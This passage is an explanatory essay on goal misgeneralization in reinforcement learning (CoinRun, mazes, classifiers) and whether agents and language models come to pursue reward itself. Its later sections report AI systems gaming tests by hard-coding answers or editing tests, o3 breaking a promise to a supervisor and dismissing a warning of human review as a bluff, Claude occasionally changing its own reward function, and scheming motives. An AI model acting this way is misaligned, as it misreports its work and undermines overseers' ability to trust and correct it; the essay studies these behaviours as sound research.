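One could test the first of these explanations by running the same agent without a partner, so that it had to try spheres and use the reward input to work out the order. If it changed course after a negative reward, that would show it could use the reward input, and ignorance of what the input meant could no longer explain why it kept following the anti-expert.

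## Does the result reflect reinforcement learning or the choice of training levels?

In the standard agents' training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so nothing in those levels could teach them to pursue the coin rather than the end. The agents' running past a moved coin may therefore reflect the choice of levels more than reinforcement learning. Readers of *Models Don't "Get Reward"* raised this objection. One called the CoinRun result "just over-fitting". Another wrote that the training "did not uniquely constrain the designer's intended objectives", and that this is true whether we think of reward as an incentive or as a means of selection.

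The result is better explained by the coin's fixed position in the training levels than by overfitting. An overfitted agent does well on the levels it trained on and badly on new levels of the same kind, but the CoinRun agents did well on new levels as long as the coin was at the end. More levels of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Shah and colleagues trained on about 1,000 times as many levels as the AI Safety Camp team, and their agents ran past the coin too.

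Koch and colleagues largely accept the point, writing that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to pick out the coin when the coin was always at the end of the level in training. They argue that this is what makes the problem hard, because realistic environments probably also contain proxies that accompany reward throughout training. In their revised paper, Langosco and colleagues say that with such levels the failure is unavoidable unless the learning method's biases happen to match what the designers intended.

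### The same mistake without reward

Systems that never receive a reward signal make the same kind of mistake. Shah and colleagues collect several cases from image classification, where a network learns from labelled pictures. One classifier was trained to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, and it then labelled any animal pictured in snow a wolf. Another, built to recognize malignant skin lesions, was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler.

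They also give an example with no neural network in it. A program books flights for a user called Alice after studying her past choices. It gives each flight a score,

$$\text{score} = \theta_c \cdot \text{cost} + \theta_s \cdot \text{stops} + \theta_n \cdot \text{night}$$

where the last term counts only for night flights, and it searches for weights that make Alice's choices come out on top. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. The program finds 1, −5 and 2. Both sets of weights explain why she once chose the first of these flights:

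| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the program's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, at night, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, at night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, by day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |

In the examples the program studied, Alice always took the only non-stop flight. Her dislike of stops is enough to explain those choices, so the examples didn't determine the other two weights. The program got both wrong and will now look for expensive night flights for her.

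The wolf classifier used snow to identify wolves, a rule that gave correct labels on its training pictures. It would be odd to conclude from this that the classifier never valued correct labels. The CoinRun agents made the same kind of mistake by following a rule that had worked on their training levels, so we can't infer anything special about what reward does to an agent from that mistake alone.

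### Moving the coin during training

If the choice of training levels caused the behavior, changing the levels should change it. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, then tested them all on levels where the coin had been moved. The more often the coin had moved in training, the less often the agent ran to the end without it. Even 2% made a large difference, and one reader of the team's graph estimated that it cut these runs by two thirds.

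This is surprising at first, because an agent loses very little by ignoring the coin in such training. Let $f$ be the share of levels with a moved coin, and $h$ the chance that an agent running right touches a moved coin anyway. Leaving aside deaths and discounting, the agent that always goes right loses on average

$$10\,f\,(1-h)$$

points per episode compared with one that fetches every coin. With $f = 0.02$ and $h = 0.55$, roughly the rate of the scripted player that only ever went right, the loss is 0.09 points out of 10.

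But ordinary levels don't penalize an agent for caring about the coin, because fetching the coin and running to the end require the same actions there. The rare levels can also make up a larger share of the training data than of the episodes. An agent that misses the coin can wander until the episode times out after 1,000 steps, while an ordinary run takes about 100. If 0.9% of episodes time out like this, they supply up to 8% of the steps in the training data.

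The updates can also be larger on those levels. When the agent reaches a coin at the wall, the critic may already predict 9.8, so the surprise is only 0.2. Suppose instead that the critic has learned to predict 1 when the agent is at a wall without a coin, and the agent then moves back and reaches the coin by chance. The surprise is 9, 45 times as large, and the program makes the actions just before the agent reached the coin more probable.

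In the sweep, agents also died or got stuck more often as the share of moved coins in training rose. A reader who asked about this in 2021 suggested that a few moved coins might teach an agent that it has to do something more complicated than go right, without giving it enough practice to do it well. Fetching a coin may also be more dangerous than running past it, since the coin can lie next to an enemy or a chasm. Either way, the extra deaths make the improvement harder to interpret, because deaths alone would lower the rate of goal misgeneralization.

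The DeepMind version of the experiment avoids this difficulty because it measured average reward, which an agent can't raise by dying. Shah and colleagues varied where the coin could be instead of how often it moved. When the coin lay anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agents coped with coins anywhere in the level at test time. The experimenters sampled positions in steps of 10%, so the coin apparently lay at 80, 90 or 100% of the level's length during this training. The agents went for coins in the first three quarters of a level, although they had never encountered one there in training.

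One experiment moved the coin a long way in a few levels, and the other moved it a little in most levels. Both changes produced agents that pursued the coin, so it is hard to maintain that reinforcement learning can't do so.

### A maze where the wrong rule lasted longer

A little variety in training isn't always enough. The AI Safety Camp team's maze agents ran to the top right corner, where the cheese had always been in training. For the revised paper, Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each new agent. The agents still headed for the corner unless the region was quite large.

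Based on simplicity, we would expect the reverse. "Go right" is a much simpler rule than "find the coin", whereas "go to the top right corner" requires an agent to find its way through a maze and is hardly simpler than "go to the cheese". If a bigger gap in simplicity made a wrong rule harder to train away, the wrong rule should have lasted longer in CoinRun than in the maze.

The shape of the levels may explain the difference. A CoinRun level is close to a corridor, so an agent that goes right until it sees a coin, and then goes to the coin, will find nearly every coin because it passes every horizontal position. Training with coins near the end is enough to teach this rule, which then works wherever the coin is. In the maze, the equivalent rule is to go towards the corner and look for cheese on arrival, which works when the cheese is near the corner but fails when it is down another branch.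 No one seems to have tested this explanation, but if it is right, the DeepMind agents may have kept their tendency to go right and only added an attraction to nearby coins.

Shah and colleagues found another case in which changing the training fixed the problem. Their agents in the world of apples, monsters and shields kept collecting useless shields after training on 25-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes lived long enough to experience a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. Shah and colleagues point out that this remedy is limited because designers have to guess in advance which differences will matter, and countless things never change in any training.

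### Why the agents learned to go right

In the training levels, going right earned just as much reward as going to the coin, which explains why the agents could learn the wrong rule but not why they did. Something about the network and the training method must have favoured going right.

According to Koch and colleagues, a network is more likely to learn a proxy if the proxy is denser than the real objective, as going right is, or if it is simpler or easier to predict. When the proxy is easier to predict, a larger network might help, because it could learn to predict the real objective as well. For CoinRun, they emphasize simplicity of action, since the agent only has to move as far right as possible.

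*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests why training might favour simple rules. A network's weights can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. In a space of three dimensions, a rule that fixes one weight is a surface, and a rule that fixes two is a line. A search that wanders through the space is more likely to hit the surface. To put it in numbers, suppose that each weight can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and that a rule needs $k$ of them to be right to within a range of width $\varepsilon$. The share of the space that implements the rule is then

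$$\varepsilon^{k}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and fetching the coin takes three more weights than going right, there are 1,000 times as many ways to go right as to fetch the coin.

The post compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", which makes the first simpler by construction. The comparison is fairer than it looks, because a policy that seeks coins also needs a rule for when no coin is in view, and in CoinRun that rule is to go right. The coin-seeking policy therefore contains the other policy plus something extra.

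The post offers all this as an untested intuition. It suggests tests, such as training a few hundred networks, randomly perturbing their weights and retraining them briefly to see how many dimensions the set of good solutions has. A commenter doubted that counting solutions was the right approach and thought the order in which a network learns things mattered more. On that view, the question is which rule the first updates strengthen most when the weights start out small and random. In the toy network with two weights, they most strengthened the general tendency to go right.

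The discussion under *Models Don't "Get Reward"* is relevant to choosing between these two explanations. One commenter warned that training doesn't draw evenly from all the networks that score well, which is a reason not to simply count solutions. Gradient descent moves in small steps and tends to end in wide basins, where the surrounding networks are also fairly good. Another commenter added that if the networks around an excellent one score badly enough, there may be no path to it. Sam Ringer, who wrote the essay, agreed that a network that scores well isn't necessarily a likely product of training, and said that which networks training is likely to produce is a wide-open question.

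So counting solutions isn't enough, but a wide basin and an early start would both favour going right. A clumsy agent that goes right still gets some coins, as the scripted player shows. Reinforcement learning may add a bias of its own, because the policy generates its own training data. Once an agent mostly goes right, most of the successes it learns from come from going right.

The result reflects both the training levels and the learning method. Several rules fit the levels equally well, and the learning method determined which one the agent learned. Another learner could have settled on a different rule or detected that more than one fit, so it is false that any reasonable learner would have done the same. It is also false that reinforcement learning teaches agents to ignore the coin.

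### Two guesses and one human choice

The ACE agent comes close to detecting that two reward functions fit its training levels equally well. Armstrong and colleagues first trained it on ordinary levels, where it recorded which situations brought reward and which didn't. It then explored 50 moved-coin levels without reward information, mostly going right, and saved the pictures from the first 50 time steps of each. The ACE algorithm compared the new pictures with the old ones and produced two guesses at the reward function, one that rewarded getting to the right and one that rewarded getting the coin.

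The program could then show a human one typical picture for each guess. The human chose the coin, which gave the program a single bit of information. The agent then trained on moved-coin levels using its own estimate of the reward instead of the real signal, which brought its score to 71.70%, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A "prudent" version of ACE used no human input and maximized the average of the two guesses, so it tried both to get the coin and to go right. It got the coin in 65.42% of levels.

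Nobody told the prudent agent that the coin was what counted, but it still beat the standard agent by more than six points. The rewarded levels evidently contained enough information to suggest the coin as a candidate, once there were pictures that showed the coin away from the wall. The standard agent had no procedure for keeping that second candidate under consideration. However, Armstrong and colleagues don't explain how the prudent agent arrives at its two guesses, so outsiders can't judge how well the method would work where the candidates are less obvious than a coin and a wall.

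### Would further learning correct the mistake?

The experimenters stopped all learning before the test. If training had continued, it might have corrected the mistake. An agent that acts on a wrong goal gets less reward than predicted, and the next update weakens its tendency to act that way. The situation then becomes familiar, and the agent stops making that error in it. On this view, goal misgeneralization is mostly a problem for systems that learn first and act afterwards.

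For CoinRun this is very probably right. An agent that runs right touches a moved coin in over half of the levels, so it would keep receiving examples of the real rule. The sweep suggests it wouldn't need many. The mistake is also harmless, because the agent just loses 10 points and starts a new level.

Self-correction fails if the first mistake does lasting damage. Shah and colleagues show this in a small grid world where an agent earns reward by chopping trees and never stops learning. Trees grow back faster when more of them are left, so the best policy is to chop few when they are scarce. But an untrained agent is so bad at chopping that any improvement increases its reward, so training favors chopping as fast as possible. Once the agent was good at it, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the world and then earned almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned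 to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained, and both the trees and the reward recovered.

That recovery depended on the program occasionally letting a new tree appear on bare ground. When the experimenters turned this off, the agent still drove the trees to extinction and then had nothing left to learn from. An agent that could edit its own reward function, or copy itself to other computers, might do something equally hard to undo.

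Self-correction also fails if the wrong goal keeps the agent away from the experience that would correct it. An agent that had learned to avoid some part of every level would never find a coin placed there. Self-correction fails, too, if the reward function doesn't cover the new case. If the designers care about something that the reward doesn't measure, an agent can get it wrong indefinitely without ever receiving less reward than it predicted.

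If further training corrects the agent, that is also no evidence that it wanted reward all along. An agent that wanted reward but was wrong about where to find it could change course as soon as it discovered its error, without any change to its weights. Continued training changes the weights until the policy behaves differently. The wolf classifier would improve in the same way if someone trained it on pictures of wolves on grass.

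### Coins as one more correlate

Those who hold that trained agents value only the correlates of reward can accept everything so far. They can reply that an agent trained on varied levels learns to pursue the coin, which is still only a correlate of reward. On this view, the experimenters replaced one correlate with another by changing the levels, and none of their agents came to want the reward signal itself.

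The reply is correct about what the experiments found. Moving the coin around never separates it from reward, so this variety in training does not favor an agent that wants the reward signal over one that wants the coin. Better levels produce an agent that collects coins, as the designers intended, but they do not help settle the dispute about whether agents value reward.

But this reply means that the run past the coin no longer counts as evidence. If the agent would have pursued the coin after training on slightly different levels, then it ignored the coin because the original training always put it at the end of the level. Coin and reward also always went together, even in the varied levels. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to make agents take much more notice of it, so a few levels where coins gave no reward and a visible sign marked what did might turn agents towards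 the sign just as quickly. Neither team trained agents on such levels.

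## Does the result carry over to planning agents and language models?

The CoinRun agents never received the reward number as an input, and the standard ones had no memory, so their behaviour may be weak evidence about better-equipped systems. Some agents plan ahead using predicted reward, and language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

### Agents that plan

Turner's essay covers only model-free methods such as PPO. A model-based agent predicts the outcomes of several possible actions and takes the action with the best one. A commenter on the essay argued that if such an agent rates outcomes by their reward, it seems fair to call reward its target.

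In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum discussion that Turner's essay prompted, one answer gives AlphaGo as an example. AlphaGo searches through possible continuations of a game of Go, and at each step of the search it follows the move

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \big(Q(s_t,a) + u(s_t,a)\big)$$

Here $Q(s_t,a)$ is the average estimated chance of winning over the positions the search has reached through move $a$, and $u(s_t,a)$ is a bonus that encourages exploration. The estimate for each position combines a network's prediction with the results of simulated games, in which a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1.

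Another commenter objected that planning agents mostly use learned predictions of reward. The rules of Go determine who has won a finished game, but nobody could write a rule that gives the correct reward for every plan an agent might imagine, such as inventing a new kind of microscope. The agent therefore has to optimize its own prediction of the reward. With enough experience, the prediction might come to match the real reward, but an agent can't try everything in a large world.

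In the tests by Langosco and colleagues, the CoinRun critic predicted a lot of reward at the end of the level whether or not there was a coin. An agent that planned its route with this critic would run past the coin to the wall and earn nothing, even though it chose every action for the sake of predicted reward. Running past the coin would therefore be no evidence that the agent didn't want reward.

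Using predicted reward to plan doesn't make an agent a reward-seeker in Turner's sense either. If the agent predicts reward from the picture alone and a programmer changes the reward for coins to 0, the agent will keep planning routes to whatever used to bring reward until further training corrects its prediction. To follow the reward signal itself, the agent would need predictions that change in response to information about the signal.

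Turner expects his conclusions to hold for many model-based methods too, including a tree search that rates positions with a trained network. He makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition. He suspects that whether the conclusions hold depends on how much of the agent's computation goes into searching while it acts.

Another critic agreed that current training doesn't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize reward, but pointed out that the researchers who design training methods are aiming for one. The critic guessed that a cheese-seeking maze agent trained with Dreamer, which learns a model of its world, would be closer to a reward maximizer than the agents of Langosco and colleagues. Turner doubted that such pressure from designers would be enough to make a policy care about reward. The maze experiment would be worth doing, but an agent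 that always found the cheese might value the cheese and not the reward.

### A network that learns to follow reward

"Model-free" describes how a network learns, but the trained network may still model its rewards. *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives an example with two levers, where only the left one gives reward at first. A network with no input learns to pull left. If the experimenter then stops the training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left.

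Now suppose the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and the levers sometimes swap during training, which otherwise uses the same method as before. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times, gets nothing, and switches to the other one, even if its weights are frozen.

The network has in effect learned to estimate how likely a swap is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and that the probability of a recent swap starts at 1%. A failure is four times as likely if the levers have swapped, so after $k$ failures in a row the odds of a swap are

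$$\frac{1}{99}\times 4^k$$

This is about 0.65 after three failures and 2.6 after four, so the network should change levers after the fourth.

The CoinRun agents resemble the first network because they received no input that could show that the rewards had changed. Turner's restriction to model-free methods therefore doesn't by itself exclude agents that follow reward. PPO can produce such an agent if the network's inputs show when rewards change and using those inputs earns more reward during training.

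Giving an agent a memory and its past rewards as input isn't enough to make it adapt. DeepMind's agent in the world of coloured spheres had both, yet it didn't abandon a misleading partner. It had never encountered one in training, whereas the second lever network was trained with swaps.

A network that follows reward may also have no notion of reward. According to the same answer, a one-line rule could replace the lever network: keep the same lever as long as past rewards add up to enough, and otherwise switch. Turner's definition concerns only choices, so it would not distinguish the network from the rule.

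According to another answer in the discussion, the more capable a planning agent is, the more accurately it will optimize reward. People are a difficult case for this view. They plan, but many say they would refuse a machine that gave them the most rewarding experiences possible, and some sacrifice their lives for others. The person who wrote the answer explains that people optimize reward badly, because the suffering of those they would leave behind is so vivid that it outweighs everything else. A reader replied that very rational people also choose what they hold dear over reward. The answer's explanation is hard to test, since any such choice can be called a miscalculation.

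### Language models already know about reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then apply reinforcement learning. The pretraining text includes descriptions of reinforcement learning, so the model has a concept of reward before the second stage begins.

This weakens part of Turner's 2022 case. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to start early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent wouldn't know about reward that early. People likewise come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. In 2025 Turner withdrew this argument for language models. He wrote that he hadn't understood that pretraining would let models think about reward early in reinforcement learning. He added that training on human feedback may well reinforce those thoughts.

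The toy network from CoinRun had no thought or signal about reward while the agent was acting, so training had none to strengthen. A language model can produce the thought "the grader will check this" before it answers. If the answer scores well, the update can strengthen both the tendency to give that answer and the tendency to think about graders.

Turner gives two more reasons he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Models may have learned from their training data the stereotype that clever AIs always want reward, and may then act it out. It also seems easier than he had thought to make a model prioritize a chosen goal, including reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

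He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward-seeker. He would concede if a published result showed a system that, more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks, chose a higher reward signal over completing the task. The preference would have to come from standard training, and the system would have to try to influence the signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. His 2022 definition required only the choice, so this last condition makes his prediction harder to prove wrong.

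### Why gaming a score isn't enough

Language models often game their scores. For instance, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests may write the expected answers into the program. One of Turner's critics holds that models do this because they optimize reward.

Turner replies that "reward hacking" can mean either trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake or finding an unintended way to do well on the task as specified. Copying in the answers is reward hacking in the second sense. The model may want reward, but it may also just want to pass the tests, or have a habit of taking shortcuts that once worked. All three would produce the same program, just as several goals produced the same run on CoinRun's training levels.

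A language model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it values reward. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in the texts it has read. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

Turner supports his view with an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function. By his count, Claude changed it in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model didn't take every chance to raise its reward, but weaker evidence that it didn't want reward, since a model that expected to be stopped might also have held back.

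### Motivations that look like reward-seeking

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains why selection might favour reward-seeking and which other motivations it would favour about equally. The argument uses Redwood's behavioral selection model, which predicts how much influence each possible motivation would gain over an AI's behaviour in deployment, given the actions it leads to in training. A motivation gains influence if it earns high reward, because training updates strengthen it, and loses its influence if it makes developers reject the AI.

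Training can strengthen a reward-seeking motivation on every task because it is a single, simple goal that always applies, while a habit that helps with only one kind of puzzle is strengthened only there. But other motivations can earn just as much reward, and which one emerges then depends on what the network learns most easily.

| Motivation | What the AI is after | When it would act differently from a reward-seeker |
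|---|---|---|
| Return on the action | The reward that follows its current action | When actions in the same episode compete for reward |
| Influence in deployment | Being the AI that developers put to work | When taking a reward would get it removed |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that it can pursue only if it gets through training | When high scores no longer serve that goal |
| Patchwork of drives | Many narrower things that together score well | In situations the patchwork doesn't cover |
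| Distorted helpfulness | What the user wants, which it takes to be whatever earns reward | When someone convinces it that the user wants something else |

Redwood Research calls the first two motivations in the table, together with reward-seeking, "fitness-seeking", because an AI with any of them aims to be selected, or aims for a close cause of being selected. The differences between these motivations can disappear in training. Language models commonly receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, the return $G_t$ then equals that reward at every step, so an AI that cares only about its current action behaves exactly like one that cares about the whole episode.

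Selection may disfavour scheming because a scheming AI has to keep reasoning that reward serves its long-term goal. If that reasoning never changes what the AI does in training, it may disappear and leave an AI that simply seeks reward. Reward-seeking, however, can be easy to notice. Developers could honestly offer an AI control of its training process in an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker should accept, while an AI that wants to be deployed should decline.

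But the test works only if the AI believes the offer. An AI that wants nothing but reward may still decline if it expects the developers to step in and retrain it. As with the moved coin, the result depends on what the AI expects as well as what it wants. Training against the test could also leave an AI that still wants reward but no longer trusts such offers.

Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting flaws in a task is acceptable, might prevent them. A model that does what its developers want can then get nearly as much reward as one that seeks reward. The CoinRun agents would fit best in the row for a patchwork of drives, if they had drives at all.

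### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Some people doubt that today's models pursue their grader's approval at all. A participant in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* complains that Anthropic's Opus models try to look successful. The participant says it is easy to get Opus to understand that users dislike this, but nearly impossible to get it to act on it, and concludes that Opus is obeying an overpowering urge rather than trying to satisfy users or even fool a careless judge. If so, Opus resembles the CoinRun agent that kept jumping against the wall.

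A reply in the same discussion points to an experiment that gives evidence for the other side. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research changed what language models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. They measured how far a model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

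The team trained each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. For a second copy, the team reversed the two preferences. The documents never described an AI acting on these preferences, so the model had no example of that behavior to imitate.

The experiment needed two parties that disagreed, because a model that learned only that the grader liked a certain style might infer that users liked it too and adopt it for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues found this kind of inference in early trials.

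They measured the difference between the two copies in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $p$ is how often the first copy takes an action that its documents say the grader prefers and the other party dislikes. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences, and $q$ is how often that copy takes the same action. A positive result means that the model followed the grader's preference over the other party's.

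In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. The team compared two checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
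|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is not very remarkable, because the late version broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents. The 9% is more informative. It comes from the condition where the leadership wanted the task done but the grader rewarded honesty, and the model nearly always gave up the task. This is close to the choice in Turner's definition between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. Honesty alone can't explain the result, since the same model broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

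Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 followed the grader's preference more often as training went on. Its choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership, or between either of them and invented EU laws. So the later versions had not just become more responsive to any authority they read about.

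To check the method, the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership, then used the method to identify which was which. It mostly worked, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. The changes it measures between versions of one model are therefore more trustworthy than its result for any single model.

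The same method gives some evidence about gaming. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one question of style, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Training that rewarded cheating made both models more responsive to what they believed about the grader, though a model can cheat without wanting reward.

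The evidence on how reward-seeking changes during training comes from a single run, mostly on short tasks, and the added documents may have changed more than the beliefs they targeted. A reader of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* commented that the method shows which authority a model has learned to put first. The reader also thought it odd for company leaders to have a strict policy on quotation marks, which might weaken their side of the contest. This objection matters less for the test with the promise, where leaders would quite plausibly care about honesty.

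The experiment doesn't show why the models care about the grader. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, members of the team write that all their results fit both a model that wants to please its grader as an end in itself and one that does so for some further purpose. They think current models probably want to please the grader as an end in itself. To test this, they suggest changing what a model believes about the grader's power over its long-term goals. A model with a further purpose should lose interest in a grader that has no such power.

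### A hint about reward in the prompt

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test on versions of o3. The user asks for an odd or an even number, and a hint in the prompt indicates that the other kind earns reward. The late version followed the hint more often than the early one, even when the experimenters wrote the hint in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language.

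The model didn't follow the hint when the experimenters replaced "reward" with "cost" or "loss", but it increasingly followed hints about a "score" or "grade" as training went on. So it was responding to what the words meant, not just to any conspicuous hint. The CoinRun agents couldn't have done this, since they had no words or concepts for reward.

The late version sometimes followed the hint even after the experimenters told it that doing so would be misaligned and that a human would review its reasoning. In some cases it reasoned that this threat was a bluff. The model may have wanted reward, or it may have taken the hint as better evidence of what the experimenters really wanted. The hint was only text in the prompt, and following it gave the model no control over any actual reward signal.

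A commenter argued that only something close to a reward-seeker would take such obvious bait, because a scheming model would hide its motives. Someone replied that a scheming model might correctly judge that misbehaving in a toy test carried little risk, since developers rarely retrain a model heavily over such behaviour. The released version of o3, which had also received safety training, followed the hint less often. The commenters disagreed about how much that training had removed the tendency and how much it had taught the model to recognise tests.

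### What carries over from CoinRun

Højmark and colleagues cite the CoinRun agent as an example of a system doing the right thing in training for the wrong reason. They then suggest that the wrong thing a model learns to pursue can be the reward process itself. On most of a language model's training tasks, the grader's approval coincides with what users want, much as the coin was at the end of the level during the CoinRun agent's training.

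The lesson that carries over is that good behaviour in training doesn't show which of several goals an agent pursues when those goals coincide. For language models, reward is one of the possible goals. The argument that a policy can't want a number it never receives is much weaker for them, because a language model can learn about reward by reading.

The remedy for CoinRun agents doesn't carry over so easily. Training on a few levels with moved coins taught them to fetch the coin, because they missed the reward when they ran past it. Developers can't correct a model this way if it already predicts correctly what its grader rewards. Whenever the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, the model gets more reward by satisfying the grader. If the developers correct the grader to reward what the user wants, a model that pursues reward scores as well as one that aims to help.
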